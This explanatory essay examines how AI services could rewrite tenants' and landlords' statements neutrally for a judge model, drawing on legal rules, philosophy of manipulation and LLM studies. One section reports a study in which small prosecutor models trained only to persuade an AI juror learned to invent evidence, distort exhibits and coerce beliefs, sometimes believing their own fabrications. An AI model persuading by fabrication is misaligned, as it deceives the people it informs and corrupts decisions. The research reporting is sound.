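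As with confident wording, detail helps a reader judge a statement only if honest parties use it more than dishonest ones. If AI writing assistants help tenants with a burnt carpet explain themselves as fully as Ana does, she loses nothing when a rewriter removes the detail from her explanation. A service can check whether honest parties give more detail by looking at closed cases where an inspection settled the question.

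### What rewriters change without being told to

Ana's rewriter made one small slip. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger ones. The researchers took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had drafted in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and then revised after an expert commented on each draft. They gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They tried five kinds of instruction, from expanding the essay to making only the necessary edits.

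The students barely changed the kinds of words they used. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. In general revisions, they used 37% to 54% more words with positive associations and 24% to 38% more with negative ones. These counts come from a word list that ignores context, but a designer still can't assume that a model will make a statement calmer by default. Inoshita's rewriter reduced emotion because its prompt asked for that.

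One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku was told to fix the grammar without changing the content, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and still concluded that America was not ready. The rewrite dropped "perhaps" and gave a reason that contradicts the conclusion. A judge model that read such a rewrite in a dispute would probably blame the party for the contradiction.

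Abdulhai and colleagues also used software that places texts on a map, with similar texts close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models moved them further and in much the same direction. Distance on the map reflects style as well as meaning, and the experts had asked for some changes of substance, so part of this movement was legitimate. None of the prompts asked for a neutral rewrite that keeps every claim, and such a prompt might do better.

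In a separate experiment, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without AI and 55 with the option to use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral answers in their essays was 69% higher than among people without AI. Because participants chose how much to use the model, the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions. The equivalent error in a dispute would be to rewrite "There was no burn" as "The parties disagree about the condition of the carpet", which is true but leaves out Ana's answer.

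Models also differ from people in what they emphasize. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, each of which had one review by a person and one that detection software classed as AI-written. The people were 58% more likely to list poor clarity as a weakness, and the models were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. A model rewriting a party's statement may likewise replace the party's priorities with its own if it is free to choose the order of the points and how much space each gets.

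### Lost details and the rewriter's own slant

Specific facts seem more likely to disappear than abstract ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split news stories and moral dilemmas into single facts and marked those whose omission could change a reader's judgement. They divided the facts among several AI agents, which discussed the case for three rounds. By the end, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the marked facts no longer appeared in any agent's contribution, depending on the model, the type of case and which agents could read each other's messages. The surviving facts were more abstract than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale. According to GPT-5's ratings, what remained supported a misleading account of 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories.

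Discussion is a harsher test than rewriting, because each agent responds to the others instead of restating a text. Wan and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 agents on the news stories for three rounds without contact between them, and those agents lost 19.2% of the marked facts, compared with 67.8% in full discussion. The lower figure, about one important fact in five, is probably a better guide to what happens when several models in a row restate a statement. Ana's hour with the earring is the kind of detail at risk. A model might replace it with "The tenant inspected the carpet," which is shorter and more abstract, and sounds like something anyone might say.

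A rewriter may also treat the two sides differently. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Some prompts told the model to act as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side, and others only asked for a summary. The summaries written in a lawyer's role included fewer of the facts, even though o1's were much longer. In criminal cases, o1's summaries for the defence averaged 670 words, against 337 for its summaries with no role. Three people with Swiss legal training saw the same pattern in a sample of ten cases.

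A model arguing for a client predictably leaves facts out. The summaries written with no assigned role are more relevant to a rewriter, and they were not clearly neutral either. Cho and colleagues scored each summary by subtracting the share of unfavourable facts it included from the share of favourable ones. In criminal cases, two scoring models gave the no-role summaries 0.047 and 0.048 in the defendant's favour, while the summaries written for the defence scored 0.012 and 0.041. These gaps are small compared with the variation in the scores. In private-law cases, the no-role summaries favoured the plaintiff according to one scoring model and the defendant according to the other. The scores therefore don't show which way an instruction to "summarise" leans, so a designer has to test the rewriter directly.

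One way to test a rewriter for bias is to submit the same statement twice, labelled once as the tenant's and once as the landlord's. "The carpet had no burn when I last saw it" could come from a tenant who has moved out or from a landlord describing the day the tenancy began. If the rewriter keeps more claims, or more exact ones, under one label, it is favouring that side.

### Who gains and who loses

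Neutral rewriting most clearly helps a party who has a good case but writes badly. Priest's rewrites removed most of the advantage of educated and better-off styles of complaint, at least with one judge model. Speakers of less prestigious dialects may gain even more. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, gave language models texts in African American English and in Standard American English. The models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. A rewrite in standard English would hide the dialect from the judge model, but the rewriter still reads the original and may have the same prejudice.

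Second-language writers could gain for the same reason, but they also run a greater risk of a wrong rewrite. German speakers sometimes write "until" when they mean "by", so a tenant who writes "I had to leave the flat until Friday" may mean that she had to move out by Friday. A fluent rewriter might report that she was away until Friday, which implies that she came back. All the participants in the happiness experiment were native English speakers living in the United States, so it offers no evidence about second-language writers. Abdulhai and colleagues do cite Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), who found that AI writing suggestions pull people's prose towards Western styles. A service could let parties write in their strongest language and check the rewrite in that language too, but translating the text for the judge model adds another step at which meaning can change.

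The parties most likely to lose from neutral rewriting are those whose case depends on detail or on an account that only they could give. The other side can disprove a specific claim more easily than a vague one, so a party with something to hide often has reason to be vague. For example, if Ana's landlord was in the bedroom that morning, he can dispute her claim that she was looking for an earring. When a rewriter replaces such details with something general, her statement reads more like one from a tenant who never looked at the carpet. In disputes about distress, rewriting hurts people whose own words showed how severe the distress was.

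Softened wording can also help the party who is wrong. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models judged whether claims from scientific papers matched a table or figure, before and after the claims were reworded. Some rewrites made the claim more cautious, such as by changing "46.6%" to "approximately 46.6%". These rewrites raised every model's average probability of accepting a claim, by 1.8 to 6.2 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and by 2.4 to 9.0 points when the evidence contradicted it. The increase was larger for contradicted claims in eight of the 11 models.

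Part of that rise is reasonable, because a vaguer claim is easier to satisfy, and most of the models were about as accurate as before. But in a close case, a rewriter that makes both parties' figures vaguer may help the party whose figures were wrong more than the other party.

### Checks that need no help from the parties

The first check compares the original and the rewrite claim by claim. Software looks for each of the original's claims in the rewrite, then searches in the other direction to catch additions. It can also follow Wan and colleagues in marking the claims that could change the decision, so that omitting a light bulb counts less than omitting a witness. People need to review these marks. In the discussion experiment, three people did so and agreed only moderately on which facts were critical.

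People also disagree about whether a claim has changed. Wu and colleagues had four researchers compare 282 altered claims with the originals, and the researchers judged that 81.8% had kept their meaning. The figure ranged from 74.5% for claims that a model had reworded to impress reviewers to 90.0% for claims that had gained a single decorative word. But the researchers often disagreed about which claims had changed, with an agreement score of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That statistic runs low when most answers are the same, and one that allows for this gave 0.71. So people can largely agree that a rewriter is reliable overall but disagree about which sentences it got wrong, and a party's case may depend on one of those sentences.

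Restoring the party's own words whenever any checker reports a change in meaning is safer than taking a majority vote on each sentence, which would hide disagreement among the checkers. The judge model then reads an occasional sentence in the party's style, but this gives a good writer very little advantage.

Comparing claims can't detect a loss of emphasis, so it would flag only the missing mention of hands and knees in Ana's four tidy sentences. The comparison also depends on a complete list of claims. If the same model makes the list and rewrites the statement, it may overlook the same claim both times.

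A partial remedy is to have a second rewriter work from the original statement without seeing the first rewrite, so that it doesn't repeat its omissions. Software then compares the two versions and flags any claim that appears in only one. This catches random slips, such as a dropped date, but is weak against habits that models share. The three models that revised the students' essays came from different companies and still moved the essays in the same direction.

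Wan and colleagues tested whether mixing models helps. On the news stories, a group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the marked facts after three rounds. This was better than a group of three GPT models, which kept 35.7%, but worse than groups made up entirely of Gemini 3, which kept 62% to 65%, or Qwen 3.5, which kept 70% to 72%. GPT-4.1 lost far more facts than the others and lowered the mixed group's result. Before adding a second rewriter, a designer should check whether a better first one would preserve more.

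### Asking the party

Only Ana knows what she meant, so the third check is to show her the rewrite. The American Arbitration Association has built its AI Arbitrator around this step. Parties first correct the summaries of their own submissions. The model then summarizes the whole case, including both sides' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on that summary too, and their comments go to the human arbitrator. The aim is to give the arbitrator a clearer record, according to the association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026).

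After that, the parties see nothing until the final award, because the model's analysis of the issues and its draft award go only to the arbitrator. If the analysis omitted a claim that Ana had confirmed, she couldn't object, and the arbitrator would have to notice. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the arbitrator is responsible for catching such errors. Both parties must agree to use the system.

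The Association now reports cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% faster. In October 2025, weeks before the launch, it reported nearly the same figures from early testing. It doesn't say how many cases the current figures are based on or how often parties correct a summary. The correction rate would be the more useful of the two to anyone designing a rewriter, because it would show how often a model misstates a party's case in a way the party notices.

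Confirmation may also help parties accept the result. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, a podcast episode from the time of the launch, Bridget McCormack, then chief executive of the American Arbitration Association, describes the system restating a party's case and asking "Did I get it right?" She cites research showing that people who feel heard will accept a decision against them and still trust the process more. But the Association's summaries follow the structure of the party's own submission. A neutral rewrite in a fixed order and style may not make Ana feel heard, even if it contains every claim.

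A party may also feel heard even if the rewrite is inaccurate. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it and others only afterwards, when their comments could not change it. The students who commented afterwards still thought the process fairer than students who had no say, though less fair than those who commented beforehand. A service that measures its rewriter by party satisfaction could therefore rate it highly even if it leaves out claims.

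Parties may also approve text that misrepresents them. In the happiness experiment, heavy users of the model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. A polished summary is easy to approve, particularly for people who read slowly or in a second language. The rewrite is often meant to help these people, but they are the least likely to spot a mistake in it.

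### How advocacy returns through corrections

A party with a lawyer can put persuasion back into the rewrite by asking for corrections. Suppose the rewrite of Jon's statement reads "The landlord states that there is a burn on the bedroom carpet." His lawyer asks to add "of a kind that results from careless use." Then she asks for the burn to come first, since it's the main point, and for "damage" instead of "mark" throughout. Jon may well have meant all of this, so each request is defensible as a matter of accuracy. After a dozen such changes, the neutral rewrite reads like a lawyer's brief in the third person, while Mara, who has no lawyer, has just clicked "confirm" on hers.

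The service can limit this by accepting only three kinds of correction: a claim is missing, a claim is wrong, or the rewriter added one. The party points to the words in its original statement that support the correction, and the rewriter makes the change in its own style. Jon did not mention careless use in his original statement, so he has to put that claim in a further statement, which Mara can read and answer. The rule also applies to honest parties, so if Ana realises only when she sees the rewrite that she forgot to mention the friend who helped her search for the earring, she will have to submit that separately.

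The designer can measure how much advocacy gets through by having a strong model and a weak model each correct the same rewrites for the same party. The judge model then decides the disputes with each set of corrections. If the party wins noticeably more often with the stronger model's corrections, the correction step is restoring some of the advantage that the rewriter removed. Tightening the rules on corrections should reduce the gap, but the designer also has to plant errors in some rewrites and check that parties can still get them fixed.

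### Going back to the original

The last check is to let the judge model consult the original statement. It comes last because the original's style can then sway the judge model again, much as unfiltered text did in Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia experiment. Each sentence of the rewrite can have a number linking it to the original words, so that the judge model doesn't have to read the whole statement. When it has to decide whether Ana really looked at the carpet, it can retrieve just that passage, which includes "on my hands and knees."

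A judge model's questions will cover only the sentences it can see, though. If the rewriter drops the earring altogether, there is no number to follow and no sign that anything is missing. To catch this, the service can decide the dispute twice, once from the rewrites and once from the originals, and send it to a person if the results differ. They may differ because better writing swayed the judge model in the second run, because the rewriter lost something that mattered, or just because the judge model is inconsistent. Running each version several times would help rule out inconsistency. To tell the other two causes apart, the person has to read both versions side by side.

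## Deciding which emphasis to keep

A person who compares Ana's original statement with its rewrite can see which emphasis the rewriter lost, but still has to decide whether to restore it for the judge model. If manipulation means influence that doesn't work by giving the reader good reasons, then removing manipulation and keeping everything else goes wrong in cases that matter to a dispute service. Mara's four photographs are good reasons to believe that four rooms were clean, but they still mislead.

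### Wording and relevance

A neutral rewrite applies the simplest test, which is to separate wording from content. This works for "absolutely" in "absolutely spotless", which can be removed without changing the claim, but not for "theft" or "may", which are part of the claim.

A test based on wording can also mistake ordinary politeness for a trick. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong, so that the comments engaged more with the other person's view. The rewritten comments kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases and were just as critical, but they scored much higher on standard measures of sycophancy. A service that screened statements with a similar detector might penalise Mara for writing "I understand that Jon wants to look after his flat."

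Relevance is a better test for content. Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, opens by criticising handbooks that teach speakers to stir up pity and anger. Aristotle compares moving a judge to anger or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he praises the Areopagus, an Athenian court that made speakers keep to the subject. He thinks a party should only show whether something happened, and the judge should decide whether it was important or just.

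Taken literally, Aristotle's rule that parties should argue only the facts would remove all emphasis, which is how a party tells the judge what is important. He reasoned that citizens in an assembly have their own interests at stake and can guard against irrelevance themselves. Judges in a court decide other people's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and give in to the speakers. A judge model has nothing at stake in Mara's deposit either. But the same chapter defends rhetoric, partly because someone who can argue both sides can refute an unfair argument. If Ana could only list facts, she couldn't point out that an hour spent searching the carpet makes her a good witness to its condition.

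The relevance test rules out the prediction by Mara's friend, but a fact can be relevant and still have far more influence than it should.

### Weighing value against risk

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its "probative value" (how much it helps to prove something) is "substantially outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice", or by other problems such as confusion and delay. The drafting committee's note, which Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) reproduces, defines unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often but not necessarily an emotional one.

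The word "substantially" favours the party offering the evidence, because a judge who finds the value and the risk about equal has to admit it. The committee also left surprise off the list of grounds for exclusion, since giving the other side more time is usually a better remedy. A dispute service can copy both choices. If Jon raises the burn late, Mara should get another week, and the rewriter should keep the burn in his statement.

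Judges weigh this by intuition, but a designer can partly measure it. Suppose the service has 1,000 closed disputes that an inspection settled, and runs the judge model on each with and without one type of material. If including friends' predictions corrects 4 decisions and makes 30 correct ones wrong, after allowing for the noise floor, the service should delete them. If including personal hardship corrects 25 and makes 30 wrong, the harm outweighs the benefit, but not substantially, so under a rule like 403 the service would keep it.

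### A story or a bare statement

In *Old Chief v. United States*, Justice Souter (1997) explained for a five-to-four majority of the US Supreme Court when a bare admission can replace a party's own evidence. After a fight involving at least one gunshot, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault and with possessing a gun despite an earlier conviction for an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to admit that he had a conviction that barred him from having a gun, so that the jury would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, the trial judge let the jury see the record of the conviction, and the jury found him guilty.

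The Supreme Court held that the judge should have kept the record out. Souter accepted that the name of the earlier crime was relevant, but jurors might conclude that a man who had assaulted someone once had probably done it again, or that he deserved punishment anyway.

Souter then reasoned that a judge should consider the available substitutes as well as the evidence itself. If judges weighed each item on its own, a party could always offer the most prejudicial version first and fall back on a milder one if the judge rejected it. When a less prejudicial substitute proves as much, the judge has much less reason to admit the original. Old Chief's admission proved everything the gun law required, because that law depends on the class of crime, not its name.

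The neutral rewrite "completely clean" can replace "absolutely spotless" because it proves about as much and is less likely to sway the judge model.

The same opinion defends the general rule that a defendant can't force the prosecution to swap its evidence for an admission. "A syllogism is not a story," Souter wrote. He gave three reasons for letting a party tell its story in full:

- One piece of evidence can bear on several points. An account of a shooting can show how the victim died and also what the killer intended.
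- Concrete detail helps jurors face a hard duty, such as a verdict that sends someone to prison.
- Jurors expect certain kinds of proof, and may hold a gap against the party that seems responsible for it.

An old conviction is an exception because it lies outside the events on trial, so a bare admission leaves no hole in the story.

Justice O'Connor's dissent argued that proving a required part of the offence can't be unfair, and that courts convict people of particular crimes, not of "a felony". She thought an unnamed crime would puzzle jurors as much as any other gap in the story. She also thought that an instruction to the jury could limit the harm, but the instruction in this trial gives that idea little support. According to a footnote in FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the judge told jurors to use the conviction only to assess Old Chief's believability as a witness, although he never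 testified. The judge also told them not to treat it as evidence of guilt, but the gun charge depended on it, so jurors who followed the instruction literally would have had to acquit him of that charge. Judge models don't reliably follow instructions to ignore things either, as the tests with persuasive maths solutions and suggested trivia answers found.

Souter's point about evidence that proves several things at once applies fully to judge models. Ana's search for the earring shows that she looked at the carpet, how closely she looked, and why she remembers. His point about hard duties hardly applies to a model deciding who gets £1,200. Whether a model holds gaps against a party is an empirical question, as it was for jurors. *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) discusses the jury research needed in light of the case, and a designer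 can run the equivalent research on a judge model in an afternoon. Telling the model that the service, not the party, shortened the text would also help.

A rewriter can usefully distinguish status from story. Mara was the tenant, the deposit was £1,200 and the tenancy ended in June. These are matters of status, and one bare line is enough for each. What happened in the bedroom is a story, and the rewriter should keep its details even when they seem decorative.

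### Tone and weight

Wikipedia's neutrality policy has separate rules for tone and weight. Editors have to describe a dispute in an impartial tone without taking part in it. They also have to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. An article can be impartial in every sentence and still break the policy by giving a fringe theory half the page or the opening paragraph. Equal space can make a weak view look as strong as a well-supported one.

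No published sources show how much space a rewrite should give each item in a dispute. The nearest equivalent is the list of questions the service has to decide, with the amount of money at stake in each. If Jon claims £900 for a burnt carpet and £5 for a light bulb, the rewrite can put the carpet first and keep more detail about it, whichever party raised it, so that neither party controls the emphasis. This rule will sometimes give a £5 item too little weight. If Mara can prove she replaced the bulb Jon charged her for, the judge model has a reason to doubt his other charges.

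### Does the influence work through reasons?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing the target's reasoning, tricking the target, or putting pressure on them short of coercion.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits influences that the target doesn't notice, which probably include a judge model's preference for bullet points. But people usually notice nagging and guilt trips, which are still manipulative. Conversely, a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs works on feelings and may teach the viewer nothing new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative.

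The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a version of the trickery account in 1996. On his view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A false belief falls short, and so does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant, which is the worry about emphasis. Mara's remark about decent people draws attention away from the carpet and towards Jon's character. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one but argues that it fails. The encyclopedia's counterexamples are charm, nagging and peer pressure, which can work without giving the target any faulty belief or feeling.

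Defenders of the account also disagree about whether the standards that count are the manipulator's own or the correct ones. Applying the manipulator's standards when rewriting would require knowing what Mara privately thinks of her argument. Applying the correct ones would require knowing how much attention the argument deserves, which is a large part of what the judge model is meant to determine.

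People can also manipulate with good reasons. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader who sincerely believes her conclusion and offers true reasons for it, but leaves out a fact because she suspects it would lead her listener to the wrong answer. Mara might be doing this if she knows that the burn was there when she moved in and keeps quiet because she expects the judge model to blame her for it. Everything she wrote is a good reason, so she would not count as manipulative under a definition that covers only bad reasons.

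Breakey makes an exception when the listener has a compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as with a salesman or an advocate. Most people expect that of a party to a dispute, so whether Mara's silence counts as manipulation depends partly on what the service asked for. A reader should expect gaps if the form's instruction is "Argue your case", but can fairly expect a complete list if it is "List all damage you know of". A service can therefore make hiding the burn clearly wrong, and its half-truth rules easier to apply, by asking for all known damage.

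Breakey accepts putting the strongest points first and leaving out weaker ones when space is short, but not burying an awkward fact in the small print to hide it. Breakey also suggests a "sunlight test" of whether a tactic would still work if the listener understood it and agreed to it. The test suits people better than judge models, because persuasive language can sway the models even after a warning.

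A designer who can't observe a party's motives or a model's reasoning can still run the dispute with and without a passage to see whether it changes the decision. Someone then has to judge whether the evidence justifies the change. This test replaces the definition of manipulation with a question about the text, and it covers the four photographs, which the definition left out.

### Could the other side answer it, or use it?

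Another test is whether the opponent can reply. If Mara writes "The wall leaks", Jon can send a plumber's report, but he can't rebut flattery of the judge model or bold type. The test is easy to apply and doesn't depend on any theory of reasoning.

It is too strict on private experience, though. Nobody else was in the bedroom while Ana looked for her earring, so her landlord can't contradict her, but her account is still evidence. It is also too lenient on volume. Jon's lawyer could list thirty small defects, each of which Mara could answer if she had a free weekend and knew what to look up. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) similarly argues that people without lawyers write the inputs most likely to make legal AI go wrong and are also the least able to notice when it has. A service that relies on replies should therefore ask Mara about each defect that carries a charge, and shouldn't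 treat her silence as agreement.

The last test is whether a party would accept the same move from its opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes similar conditions for democratic debate, which rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept and to emotions the persuader doesn't share. If Mara would object to Jon writing "No decent tenant hides a burn", she can't reasonably insist on the remark about decent people in her fifth sentence.

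But a party with an expensive lawyer may be glad to let both sides use every trick, because it expects to win. The other side also can't always make the same move. Jon, for example, can't mention a daughter in hospital if he has no children. Asking about rules is more useful than asking about individual moves. Groups of landlords and tenants could agree on a list of permitted moves before any dispute begins, when nobody knows which side will have the better writer.

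### What the AI prosecutors did

For *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues had to make these distinctions precise enough for a model to apply. They used 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. In each, a small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check the prosecutor's statements against it.

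They sorted 42 persuasion techniques into 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones. The acceptable list is broad and includes appeals to fear and guilt, emotional storytelling, framing and time pressure. The table shows where they drew the line between similar techniques.

| What the prosecutor does | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Argues hard from an item stated accurately | A man of similar build was nearby, which points to the defendant | Acceptable |
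| Sounds certain about the whole case | Guilt is beyond any doubt | Acceptable |
| Distorts an item on the list | The witness identified the defendant inside the shop, when the witness had seen only a man of similar build nearby | Misrepresentation |
| Invents an item | There is a handwritten note, when the list has none | False information |
| Dictates the juror's belief | The evidence puts the probability of guilt above 90% | Belief coercion |

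For a dispute service, the most useful distinction is between misdescribing a piece of evidence and arguing from it. "My photographs of four rooms show no damage, so the flat was undamaged" is a weak inference from an accurate description, and the rewriter should keep it as Mara's argument. "My photographs show that the whole flat was undamaged" misdescribes the same photographs, and software can check the description against the files.

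The rule on dictating beliefs fits worse, because its definition also covers stating the decision the reader ought to reach, which every party does when it asks for money.

The researchers trained the prosecutors with a reward for raising the juror's belief in guilt, and almost nothing else. With an initially sceptical juror, the average rise in belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of different unacceptable techniques per case increased by more than 25%, and invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, one prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the collection of trials ends in 1913.

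How well a technique persuaded did not show whether it was legitimate. The techniques most strongly associated with a persuaded juror included misrepresentation, invented evidence and dictating beliefs, but also logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point), and the training rewarded them all alike.

When the researchers asked a prosecutor model whether its own fabricated claims were true, it sometimes accepted them, and it did so more often as training went on. A test of manipulation based on intent would excuse the claims it accepted, although they mislead a juror just as badly. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at it but hardly reduced their use of unacceptable techniques. Penalising those techniques directly cut their number by more than half, though it also made the gains in persuasion much smaller. It reduced coercion more than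 distortion.

The set-up rewarded lying unusually strongly. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and nobody spoke for the defence. The trained prosecutors were also small models. An automatic judge identified the techniques, and reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on a sample of 30 cases. Still, training an AI assistant to win deposit disputes would create much the same reward, so a service should check claims about exhibits against the exhibits. It has no complete list of evidence for checking a party's other claims, and a claim it hasn't seen before may be invented or true.

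### Mara's statement, sentence by sentence

Each test fails somewhere, so it is safer to combine them and to take the steps that add information before the one that removes it:

1. Write down the questions to decide, using the tenancy agreement and the service's rules.
2. Ask for support where a claim rests on something the party could show, and send every claim to the other side.
3. Attribute opinions, predictions and moral judgements to whoever holds them.
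4. Restate a passage if plainer words would prove as much. Otherwise keep the party's own.
5. Delete a passage only if it bears on none of the questions, or if tests show that its risk substantially outweighs its value.

For a binding decision about Mara's deposit, the procedure gives these results.

| Passage | Action | Reason | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Absolutely spotless" | Restate as "completely clean" | Plainer words prove as much, and Mara was there | If she meant that there was not a mark anywhere, the rewrite hides a false claim |
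| 2. Photographs of four rooms | Keep, and add that Mara is the one submitting them | They are evidence about those rooms | The judge model treats four rooms as a sample of the whole flat |
| 3. Friend's prediction | Ask whether the friend saw the flat, then delete the prediction | A forecast proves nothing about the flat | The service loses a witness if it deletes before asking |
| 4. Daughter in hospital | Keep for the missed inspection, and leave out of the run on the carpet | It may excuse her absence, but it doesn't change the cost of a burn | Jon may need it to argue that she had no time to clean |
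| 5. "Theft" and decent people | Attribute the moral view, and ask whether she is accusing Jon of dishonesty | The accusation could matter, and her opinion of him doesn't | A leading question turns anger into a formal accusation |
| The burn she left out | Ask for a bedroom photograph, and send her statement to Jon | No rewrite can supply a missing fact | Jon doesn't reply, and the judge model takes his silence as proof that there was no damage |

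The third and fifth rows are the most open to argument. Some designers would keep the prediction in the third row and attribute it to the friend, since judge models may give it little weight anyway. The reasons to delete it are that Jon can't usefully answer it and that it bears on none of the questions. Whether to keep the accusation in the fifth row depends on the rules. If the service can penalise a landlord who acts in bad faith, it has to decide whether the accusation is true.

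When a decision binds the parties, a wrong deletion may be impossible to correct. The service should therefore show Mara each deletion when she confirms the rewrite, let her contest it, and keep her original for any appeal. If it is unclear whether a passage matters, it should stay in.

### Advisory mediation

A mediator who only suggests a settlement can keep more of the emphasis, because Jon can refuse the proposal if Mara's anger sways the mediator. The material cut in the table is also often what a mediator most needs. The friend's prediction explains why Mara might turn down a fair offer, so the mediator should keep it and talk to her about it. The word "theft" suggests that she wants Jon to admit he treated her badly, and an apology might matter more to her than another £50. The mediator should see the fourth and fifth sentences in Mara's own words.

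Mara may be willing to tell a mediator about the burn in confidence, which could make an agreement much easier, but she won't if the service passes everything on to Jon. In mediation, the service should ask her about the bedroom privately and get her permission before telling him what she says. She also needs to know beforehand whether a judge model could read her answer if the talks fail.

If the mediator suggests £700, Mara may treat it as a ruling on what she is legally owed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that AI's apparent authority can make people without lawyers more likely to believe a wrong answer. Any figure should therefore come from a judge model that reads only the rewrites, even though the mediator reads the parties' original words.
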